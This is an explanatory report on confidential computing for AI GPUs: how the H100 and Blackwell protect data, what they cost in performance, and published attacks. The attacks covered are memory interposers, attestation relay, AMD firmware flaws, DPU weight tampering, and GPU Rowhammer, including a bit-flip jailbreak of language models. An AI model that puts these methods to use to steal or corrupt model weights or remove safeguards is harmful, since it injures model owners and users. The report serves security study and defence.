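Open software allows a stronger check. CENSUS took a published Ubuntu Linux image, built a bootable system from it and compared the expected measurements with those in the CPU's report. Several matched, which tied the report to software that anyone can inspect. The testers could confirm the measurement of Google's virtual-machine firmware with a Google tool, but Google had not released the source code. Customers are in a similar position with the H100's firmware.

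Secrecy also makes it harder to look for flaws. Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the CPU and the GPU. The open driver code helped them assess five, at least in part, but they marked the security of the sixth as unknown because it runs through closed NVIDIA software.

Nertney explains that NVIDIA began encrypting firmware with its T4 GPU so that attackers could not easily search it for vulnerabilities. Competitors could also learn from unencrypted code, although Nertney does not mention this. Encryption slows attackers, but it also shuts out researchers who would report the vulnerabilities they found. An attacker who steals the code or extracts it from a chip can then study it while fewer researchers are looking for the same vulnerabilities.

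Caliptra offers some evidence for both sides. Its code had already been independently audited when Caspia Technologies (2026) ran an automated tool over more than 300,000 lines of it and reported 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority findings. The company described one example, a weakness that could make it easier to force the chip into a protected state by causing a hardware error. Caspia sells the tool, and the tool's warnings do not prove that an attack would work. Still, an outside company could look for weaknesses and offer to help fix them without asking the designers for access, and an attacker could have run a similar search.

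A chipmaker could make the root of trust open source and keep the rest of its firmware closed. Customers could then inspect the code that checks and measures everything else, but they would still have to trust the maker about the firmware that code loads.

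## How is data protected while the chip computes on it?

In confidential mode, the customer's virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 encrypt the data they exchange. The data is unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the chip works on it, but a firewall blocks the host from accessing that memory. This barely slows the arithmetic, but it adds overhead to every transfer between CPU and GPU. Measured throughput losses range from almost nothing to nearly 40%, depending largely on how the software handles those transfers.

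### The path of one block of weights

Suppose a customer has checked the GPU's attestation and released the key to its model, so the decrypted weights are now in the memory of its confidential virtual machine. The CPU blocks attached devices, including the GPU, from reading that memory. The weights therefore have to pass through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that the virtual machine and the GPU can both reach. NVIDIA (2025) calls it a bounce buffer in its release notes. The hypervisor can read it too, so nothing secret should enter it unencrypted. According to Gu and colleagues, a block of weights probably travels like this:

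1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the block with AES-GCM.
2. The software places the encrypted block and its authentication tag in the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine, a circuit on the GPU that moves data, fetches the block over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to the compute protected region, a closed-off area that takes up most of the GPU's HBM.
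5. The arithmetic units read the weights from there at full speed.

Results return by the same route. NVIDIA's engineers took the idea for the protected region from an older feature of their graphics chips, which kept decrypted films in a restricted part of memory so that users could not copy them.

The firewall stops the host from reading the protected region. Once an arithmetic unit has accessed the region, the hardware also blocks that unit from all memory outside it, so a faulty or malicious program cannot simply write the weights somewhere the host can read them. Copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it first.

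These protections don't stop someone from opening the package and reading the HBM directly, an attack NVIDIA excludes from its threat model. Sources disagree about whether the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 encrypts its HBM, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe the memory of the B300 they tested as firewalled and unencrypted.

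Protection has another gap when a model needs several H100s. NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe for groups of eight Hopper GPUs. Gu and colleagues explain that these GPUs encrypt their traffic with the CPU but, for speed, not their traffic with each other. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections between the GPUs could read the intermediate results. Blackwell adds encryption to those connections.

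### Session keys, counters and wiping

When the driver in the virtual machine starts, it agrees on a shared secret with the GPU System Processor through a key exchange. Both sides derive 44 session keys from that secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor, six protect traffic to SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the copy engines, of which software sees eight on an H100, each with four keys. Ordinary programs use one key for data going to the GPU and another for data coming back, and the driver has its own pair, so a program never needs the keys that protect the driver's traffic.

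Many channels, or separate streams of work, can share one copy engine and its keys, but each channel has its own message counters. The copy engine uses these counters to reject an old block that an attacker puts back in the staging buffer, which guarantees freshness on the way to the GPU. Inside the HBM, freshness depends on the firewall keeping attackers from writing there.

Data can also remain in memory after the program that used it ends. In their survey of protections and attacks, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) note that GPUs have historically lacked the CPU's safeguards against one program reading data another left behind. When a program on a confidential H100 frees memory, the driver sends commands to SEC2 to overwrite that memory with zeros. The driver divides a large area into chunks and attaches an authentication tag to the commands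 for each, so the host cannot change them undetected. SEC2 can also reset the GPU, which deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again.

### What leaks on the way

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what the drivers sent, and by reading the shared memory from the host as an attacker would. They found six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU.

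| Data path | What stayed protected | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, message lengths and other metadata |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The data | How long each transfer took |
| Reports of memory errors | The reports | A pointer that moves when an error occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | The commands that move data | The queue used to set up the protected channels |
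| Wiping of memory | The commands' integrity | The commands' contents and the signals that report completion |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Unknown | Unknown |

The command path had the most serious weakness. The driver encrypts each command but not its header, and the length given in the header can reveal the type of command. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next message, which could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers did not show that an attacker could use this to corrupt a customer's results.

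The timing leak is much coarser. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time because the fixed overhead of a request hid the difference, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could tell large transfers from small ones, but probably not much more. The researchers suggest making all requests take equally long or adding random delays.

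SEC2 can decrypt data and check tags, but it cannot encrypt, so the signals it sends back are unprotected. In principle, a malicious host could falsely signal to the driver that SEC2 had finished wiping memory. The unprotected queue for unified memory is less worrying. An attacker might point SEC2 at different commands, but SEC2 should reject any without a valid tag.

The researchers did not recover any weights or user data. They attribute the leaks to NVIDIA adding encryption to old software, where several existing paths each needed separate changes. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata as well.

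However, the weights and the user's data travel on the CUDA path, which the researchers could not judge. They saw NVIDIA's closed software fetch keys for the copy engines and inferred that it encrypts the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some direct evidence. During a copy of 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to its host, the researchers in that study recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption software, covering 8.44 gibibytes. Bulk data leaving the GPU was therefore encrypted. The test did not cover smaller items on this path, such as the settings a program starts with.

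### Other ways to protect an accelerator

*SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 51 designs for accelerator TEEs, most of them academic, and groups them by whether the controlling parts are on the host's CPU, the accelerator or both. The H100 belongs with the designs that put control on the accelerator. These designs usually require changes to the accelerator's hardware, but they let it work with CPUs from different makers.

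Graviton, published in 2018, was the earliest of these designs. It changes the GPU's command processor, the circuit that receives work from the driver. Its designers could not modify an NVIDIA GPU, so they tested the idea by emulation, which left open how well the protection would work on a real chip.

HIX followed in 2019 and puts control on the host by extending Intel's SGX and changing the connection between CPU and GPU. This protects against malicious host software, but not against physical attacks on PCIe or the GPU's memory. Someone with a bus analyser could defeat HIX, whereas on an H100 they would mostly record encrypted data.

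Other systems can work with existing chips, without new hardware. SAGE uses a program protected by SGX to check the GPU, and Honeycomb analyses GPU programs for forbidden behaviour before they run. Neither can add encryption circuits that a chip lacks.

Designers of other accelerators often have more freedom to change the chip. Microsoft's ITX, for an AI processor called an IPU, adds an encryption engine and an attestation module. It works with any host CPU, even one without a TEE, so an attack on the CPU's TEE would matter less, though the customer still has to trust the accelerator.

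TNPU is a design for neural processing units that share the CPU's memory. These chips cannot rely on HBM inside their own package, so TNPU protects the shared memory. It does this without the kind of counter tree that Intel removed from its server chips. HETEE places a separate security controller between the host and the accelerators. This avoids redesigning either side, but the connection beyond the controller then needs its own protection. Only one of the 51 designs, AccShield, is specifically for TPUs.

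Many of the 51 designs do not encrypt memory, so they cannot withstand physical attacks. The H100 does not encrypt its HBM either, but that memory is at least inside the package.

Few of these designs are ready for others to use. Wang and colleagues found that 43 of them support only one type of accelerator and that 12 have public code. In addition, 42 depend on a CPU TEE and so inherit its weaknesses.

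### Why transfers cost more than arithmetic

The arithmetic units work on unencrypted data in HBM, as they do in normal mode, so the protection adds almost no work for them. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed, but copying data from the host slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. On an H200, which is from the same generation as the H100, copying slowed from 55 to 10 gigabytes a second.

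Encryption explains only part of the slowdown. When the researchers switched off the CPU's widest encryption instructions, the transfer rate dropped by just 3.4%. A bigger problem is that in confidential mode, a program's transfers mostly run one after another, and the CPU has to wait for each to finish. Normally, AI software runs several transfers at once in the background while the GPU computes, which hides the time they take. Small transfers are slowed most because setting one up can take about 330 microseconds, however little data it carries.

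Asad and Grunseid found a different slowdown on the B200. In confidential mode, each piece of work the CPU submitted to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer than in normal mode. They simulated one step of a language model's answer, which needed about 181 submissions. Confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the submissions separately, but only 4% longer when it bundled them into one.

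The two studies differ on which overhead matters more. Yin and Wang ruled out submissions as the main cause on their B300 and traced almost all of the slowdown to small copies. The studies used different models and software, so each explanation may be right for its own system. Either way, the remedy is to communicate with the GPU less often and in larger pieces.

### Measured losses

The table shows how much less output each system produced in confidential mode than in normal mode. The number of requests handled at once is a rough guide to the batch size, which serving software adjusts as it runs.

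| Hardware | Model | Load and software | Output lost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 NVL | Llama 2 7B | Growing batch and input sizes | 7.5%, falling to 4.4% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests at once, default settings | 21.5% | Yin and Wang |
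| One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | The same, with one setting changed | 9.2% | Yin and Wang |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 64 requests at once, unmodified software | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, modified software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, modified software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

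The figures for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla, who rented the GPU from Google Cloud. The paper reports higher losses, 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the drop in speed by the slower speed instead of the normal one. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for an answer to begin. The larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so an operator who tested only under light load could buy too few GPUs.

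Larger batches usually reduce the loss because they spread the fixed overhead over more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) found this on an H200 too. But on the B200 with unmodified software, the loss grew from 34.4% at 16 simultaneous requests to 38.9% at 64. The GPU sat idle after each step while the CPU waited for a copy to finish, and a larger batch did not remove that delay.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) claims 98% of normal performance. The B200 results show that this is achievable, but only with well-tuned software. A customer who installs a standard package may lose far more than 2%. Both Blackwell studies come from confidential-computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, which have a reason to show that the performance loss can be small. However, they also published the poor results they got with default settings, which makes their better figures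 easier to believe.

The relative loss can be larger on faster chips. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the same software lost about 10% on the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000 GPU and about 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 finished the arithmetic sooner, but the transfers took just as long.

Loading a model consists almost entirely of data transfers. With the standard loader, a B300 in confidential mode took 287 seconds to load the 59-gibibyte GPT-OSS-120B model. A loader that used several secure connections in parallel took 8.4 seconds. The difference matters when an operator has to restart a failed service or switch models during the day.

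Training on several GPUs is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid found that each step of training a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer on eight B200s, which encrypt this traffic. They attribute the whole increase to communication between the GPUs, so better scheduling on the CPU cannot remove it.

A standard called TDISP may eventually make the staging buffer unnecessary. It lets a virtual machine check a device and then allow it to read protected memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe connection. Intel and AMD have designed CPU support for TDISP, and Linux gained initial support in February 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

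## Can whoever controls the server get around the protection?

Researchers have got around the protection several times, usually by attacking the server's CPU instead of the GPU. Some attacks need a small circuit board inside the server, while others work entirely in software. None of them broke the GPU's own encryption or extracted its secret key, but they could still expose a customer's model weights.

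### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

Everything a confidential GPU receives comes through the customer's virtual machine, which runs on the CPU. The virtual machine's memory holds the weights, a copy of the session keys and often the program that checks the GPU's attestation.

An attacker who can read that memory can copy the weights before they are sent to the GPU, or take the session keys and decrypt the PCIe traffic. An attacker who can also change the memory could make the virtual machine accept a GPU that failed its checks. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies that found flaws in the CPU technologies NVIDIA relies on, AMD's SEV-SNP and its Intel equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

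### What encrypted memory gives away

Both technologies encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a mode that cryptographers originally designed for storage such as disks. The processor combines a key, the memory address and the data:

encrypted data = E(key, address, data)

The processor uses deterministic encryption, so it produces the same ciphertext every time it writes the same data to the same address. Writing that data to a different address produces different ciphertext.

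Suppose a hospital's program stores the result of a yes-or-no test at one address and overwrites it for each new patient. The encrypted form of "yes" might begin with 7F and that of "no" with C2. Someone who records the memory traffic and sees C2, C2, 7F, C2 can tell that the third patient's result differed from the others. If they also know one patient's result, they can work out all four without the key.

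AES-XTS also lacks freshness, meaning it doesn't ensure that a read returns the latest value written. Suppose the hospital corrects the fourth result from "no" to "yes", but an attacker stops the new value from reaching the memory module. The next read returns the old ciphertext, C2, which the processor decrypts to a valid "no".

Intel's SGX on personal computers avoided both problems by giving every 64-byte block a version number that changed with each write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), a proposal for a new kind of protected memory, gives the formula for such a scheme:

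encrypted data = data XOR AES(key, address and version number)

XOR flips a bit of the data wherever the AES output has a 1. Each new version number changes the AES output, so the same data looks different each time it is encrypted. An old block fails its check because the processor checks it against a newer version number.

The version numbers are 64 bits long, so they take up an eighth as much space as the data. A server with a terabyte of protected memory would need another 125 gigabytes for them, plus further checks to stop an attacker from restoring old version numbers. Johnson and colleagues considered storing more of the counters on the processor, but the amount of protected memory grows only in proportion to the processor space used. Intel dropped the scheme from its servers to improve speed.

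Future processors may not have to give up protection against replayed data to run fast. *Secure Scattered Memory* divides data into shares instead of maintaining a tree of counters. It still stops replays, and it ran 10% slower than AES-XTS in the paper's experiments.

### Four attacks on the memory connection

Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 exploited these weaknesses with an interposer on the host's memory. The earlier two worked on DDR4 memory and the later two on the newer DDR5.

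| Attack | Published | Memory | What the interposer did | What the attackers could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Recorded encrypted data | Attack secrets protected by SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Redirected memory addresses | Read and change SGX memory; AMD's SEV was also affected |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Recorded encrypted data | Forge Intel attestation; extract signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
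| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discarded writes | Take over TDX virtual machines and forge their attestation; less on AMD |

In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted data that had few possible values and built a dictionary from it, much as in the hospital example. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, made two addresses point to the same place in memory, so the attacker's own software could reach SGX's memory through the second address.

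The optional integrity mode that Intel offers against Battering RAM doesn't stop WireTap, because WireTap reads data without altering it, and the mode detects only alterations.

TEE.fail applied the recording method to DDR5 and used it to extract a digital signing key. To sign something, the processor picks a secret number, used only once, and does a long calculation with it. The signing software saves time by preparing a small table of intermediate results, then taking a few bits of the secret number at a time and looking up the matching entry. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the entries' encrypted forms and learned the secret number piece by piece from which forms appeared on the memory connection. Anyone who has that number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature, so a single signature was enough.

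The key they obtained belonged to an Intel-signed program that both SGX and TDX attestation rely on. With it, they could sign a report for any software on any machine, even if it ran without protection. The key came from a server with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer could not have avoided the attack by insisting on the latest updates.

The attack also required control of the host's operating system. TDX needs at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, and the interposer could monitor only one channel. The researchers changed the operating system to place the memory they wanted on that channel. Schneier says the whole attack takes three minutes.

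AMD's newest processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory. It does not cover the wires to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues recorded the traffic there and extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code was written to take the same time whatever the key, which is a standard defence against timing leaks but does not protect against someone watching the memory traffic.

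DDRop is the first of the DDR5 attacks to interfere with memory instead of recording it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board with $159 of parts that makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and then suppresses the error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice, but this one runs at full speed. It takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack happens in software, so the installer doesn't need to return.

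On TDX, the researchers used the board to attack the tables that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears each new table before use. If the board keeps that write from reaching the table, the old contents remain, and an attacker who prepared them can give their own virtual machine access to any part of the server's memory.

In TDX's default mode, the attackers could then corrupt the settings of another customer's virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read the machine's memory. They restored the original settings afterwards, and the victim's attestation looked normal throughout. Intel's integrity mode blocks this attack but not a related one, in which attackers start their own virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrite the record of what it loaded. The backdoored machine then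 passes attestation as the trusted version. On a GPU server, a customer might send model weights to that machine even though its GPU was genuine and fully protected.

Intel and AMD placed DDRop outside their threat models, as they did with TEE.fail. SC Media reports that no simple software patch can fix the weakness. NVIDIA's customers are also exposed, because NVIDIA relies on the CPU maker to protect the host's memory. Tamper-detecting enclosures could make it harder to install an interposer.

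### Borrowing another GPU's attestation

Of the two attestation reports that a customer needs, Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's and borrowed the GPU's from a different computer.

Suppose a company rents a server with a confidential GPU from a dishonest operator. The company's verifier requests a CPU report, and the operator uses the stolen key to sign one describing a protected virtual machine that doesn't exist. The verifier also sends a random number for the GPU to include in its report. The operator passes the number to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns the signed answer. That report is fresh, its certificates lead back to NVIDIA and its measurements are correct, so the company releases the key that decrypts its model weights, and the operator can read everything.

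Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running applications in TDX virtual machines. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

The GPU's report was accurate, but none of the checks linked that GPU to the machine that presented the report.

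One remedy is to bind the two reports together. The virtual machine could create a key for its session with the GPU, and both the CPU and the GPU could include that key's hash in their reports. If an operator then paired a genuine CPU report with a report from a GPU serving another virtual machine, the hashes would not match and the verifier would reject the pair.

Checking that the CPU and GPU reports contain the same key hash would not stop an operator who has already stolen the CPU's attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack. That operator could rent a genuine confidential GPU, obtain a report from it containing the hash of a key they control, and write the same hash into a forged CPU report so that the two match.

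A more thorough solution would let the customer encrypt the weights for the accelerator itself, without trusting the virtual machine in between. Microsoft's ITX design comes closer to this, but the H100 would need more than an extra field in the report to support it.

Protecting the attestation key better would not solve the whole problem either. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps a shared master key inside SGX. They used the interposer to extract one machine's private key without attacking Intel's attestation program, and that key gave them the master key for the whole network.

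### Attacks through AMD's start-up

An operator may not need to open the server. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that breaks SEV-SNP using only software. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard firmware that prepares a computer before its operating system starts. AMD's threat model treats both as hostile, so SEV-SNP is meant to withstand this attack.

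AMD's server processors consist of several pieces of silicon joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which carries each read or write either to memory or to a device. The UEFI firmware sets up part of the routing because motherboards differ. AMD's security processor writes a table in memory that records who owns each page and stops the hypervisor from interfering with a customer's pages.

The attack exploited two mistakes. The security processor locked the routing settings only when the UEFI sent a request, so a malicious UEFI could leave them unlocked. The fabric also applied the routing rules for devices before those for memory, even when the security processor was writing to memory. The researchers used both mistakes to redirect the security processor's writes to a device address, where they disappeared. The table stayed unprotected, but the system reported that SEV-SNP had started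 normally.

After a customer's virtual machine had passed attestation, the hypervisor could then switch it into debug mode and read and change its memory. The hypervisor could also make a malicious virtual machine pass as a trusted one. The attack succeeded every time and needed no code inside the victim's virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the researchers confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 generation. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD released patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. The details became public in April 2026.

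Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent, but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a similar attack on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that Intel's design is better.

The same group has since found other ways to misuse the fabric. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricked the security processor into writing values the attacker chose to memory. *Mior* (2026) again redirected the security processor's traffic during start-up, this time to a device the attacker controls. The researchers believe the security processor reads its values back to check them, so they used a graphics card that could return the expected answers.

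The Mior attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send server makers a further update in December. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and UEFI as well as a suitable PCIe device, but AI servers already have several such devices.

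Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in the same week, requires control of only the hypervisor. It reads data left in the processor's cache after a virtual machine fails to start, and the team used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had altered that machine to pause at the right moment, though they say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to step through the program. AMD split its fixes for Skyfall between the same August release and a platform update planned for November.

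Customers can normally protect themselves from a patched flaw by refusing any machine whose attestation shows old firmware. This check may fail on AMD's Milan (Zen 3) processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD uses a different key for each firmware version so that an old version can't imitate a new one, but someone with the seed could calculate the newer keys and sign a false report that the server is fully patched.

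These attacks matter for accelerators because AMD's CPUs are one of the two main options for hosting an NVIDIA GPU in confidential-computing mode. Gu and colleagues used SEV-SNP on AMD EPYC processors for their H100 experiments.

### Through the network or management processor

Eclypsium's attack on a model's weights went through the server's data processing unit (DPU) or its baseboard management controller (BMC). A DPU can use direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes the host's memory without involving the CPU. This helps move network traffic quickly, but it may also let an attacker who controls the DPU read and alter whatever is in memory, including a model's weights.

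Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a demonstration in partnership with NVIDIA. Besides producing the dangerous advice about chest pain, the researchers changed a model's weights so that it estimated a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such an attack could be harder to notice than a theft, since the service keeps running and most of its answers may look normal.

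Recent research suggests that an attacker who can reach a DPU or BMC over the network has a realistic chance of breaking into it. *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* reports that NVIDIA's security team analysed BMC firmware from data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits for them. In *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, installed malicious start-up software and then used the DPU to attack the host's memory. Lyakhov works at Eclypsium, which sells products for detecting this kind of compromise.

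NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, Scripps News reports. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware-security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, partly agreed. He said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access, but he saw no reason to doubt the results. An old type of attack can still work on a new system if its owner has left the defences off, and Eclypsium says the protections depend on how operators configure them.

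Confidential computing should block this route if it works correctly. A compromised DPU could delay or destroy the encrypted weights in the staging buffer, but it could not read them or change them unnoticed. A company that runs its models in normal mode lacks this protection and relies on the host's settings to limit which memory each device can access, and on keeping attackers out of the DPU and BMC.

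## Can one program on the chip attack another, or the host?

On several NVIDIA workstation cards, an ordinary program can flip bits in the card's memory, ruin another program's AI model and, on some systems, take control of the host. Researchers have not shown this on data-centre GPUs with HBM. However, programs that share a data-centre GPU can slow each other down and exchange information through shared circuits.

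### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Both hosts and accelerators use DRAM, memory that stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell regularly, about every 23 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card. The cells sit in rows, and reading one activates its whole row. Each activation makes the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes. The program never accesses the row it corrupts, so the normal permission checks do not stop it.

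Memory has become more vulnerable as its cells have shrunk. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that a bit flip took about 139,000 row activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and as few as 4,800 in a type used in phones. Memory makers added a defence that tracks the most frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers got around it on CPUs by activating more decoy rows at once than the defence could track.

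GPUs seemed harder to attack than CPUs. Their memory takes four to five times as long to respond and refreshes more often, so an attacker can activate a row fewer times between refreshes. NVIDIA also keeps secret which addresses belong to which rows.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that none of this was enough to prevent bit flips. The researchers worked out the memory layout from small differences in how long reads took. A single GPU thread is slow, but a GPU runs thousands at once, and together they reached about 393,000 activations per refresh period. Spread over the 24 rows of the largest pattern, that is about 16,400 per row, more than the 12,300 after which the weakest cell flipped.

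This narrow margin helps explain why the researchers found so few bit flips. They tested four banks (sections of a memory chip) on an RTX A6000 for 30 hours each and found eight flips. They found none on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

Eight flips in billions of bits sounds harmless, but one can be enough if it hits the right part of a weight. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

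weight = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. If the first bit of the exponent flips, 01110 becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005.

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With an input of 0.2, the original weight would contribute 0.1 to the sum, but the damaged one contributes about 6,554. The error dominates the sum and carries into later layers. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a zero as its first exponent bit, so most ordinary weights are vulnerable to this kind of flip.

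In the GPUHammer experiments, the attacker and the victim took turns on one GPU with error correction off. The attacker's program released a piece of memory that contained a weak cell, and the memory manager gave that piece to the victim's model. Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts on each of five image-recognition models, taking about half an hour per model. The most damaging single bit flip reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Flips in the fraction bits changed its accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

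Models that store their weights as small integers have no exponent to attack, so an attacker may need more flips. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on an image model of this kind that reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of 93 million bits. It also reports that fewer than ten flips can ruin a language model with a billion weights. An attacker may prefer a model that still works but has lost its safeguards. *PrisonBreak* (2025) describes how to jailbreak language models with at most 25 chosen flips, so that they answer requests they would normally refuse.

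### From one bit to the whole host

In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three further attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, all of which targeted page tables instead of weights.

A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations using the program's page table. The program can therefore reach only the memory listed in that table. But the GPU stores page tables in the same memory as other data, and Rowhammer can flip bits in them. The attackers arranged their data so that a flipped bit would make an entry in one of their page tables point to another of their page tables. Their program could then edit that second table like ordinary data and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

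Each entry also records whether an address is in the GPU's memory or the host's. The attackers could change this field to make the GPU read and write the host's memory. Many servers have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that prevents this by limiting the host memory each device can reach, but many Ubuntu systems leave it off by default.

Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of eight cards from the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada. They activated the rows on both sides of the target and averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte on the vulnerable cards. The most vulnerable of these had about 17 times as many flips as the least vulnerable. Once they had mapped a card's weak cells, they took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to all of the host's memory.

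GeForge attacks the page directory, which tells the GPU where to find the page tables. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found more than 1,100 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, so the problem was not limited to expensive workstation models. Like GDDRHammer, GeForge can reach the host's memory only if the IOMMU is off.

GPUBreach, which appeared on April 3, removed that condition because it works with the IOMMU enabled, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some host memory, because the GPU and its driver exchange information there. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found that the driver trusted the data it read from this shared memory. By corrupting that data, they made the driver write to parts of the operating system's memory that it should not have changed, which gave them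 full control of the host.

The researchers also demonstrated attacks that stayed within the GPU. They stole secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and read a language model's weights. They then changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the models' weights would not reveal this change.

### GPUThor and error correction

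These attacks all targeted memory with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC repairs single flipped bits, and the attacks produced so few flips that two rarely fell close together. NVIDIA therefore recommended turning ECC on as the main defence.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more flips. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target. Activating those neighbouring rows more often is difficult because the GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into one. The researchers found a way to keep the requests separate and learned when the memory's built-in defence acts. They could then activate the neighbouring rows 6.6 times as often as in GPUHammer.

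Tests with ECC off produced about 73,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, 75,000 on the A4500, 114,000 on the A6000 and 378,000 on the A5000. The most effective attacks on CPU memory have reached about 550,000. The complete attack took between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes on all four cards, compared with up to 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

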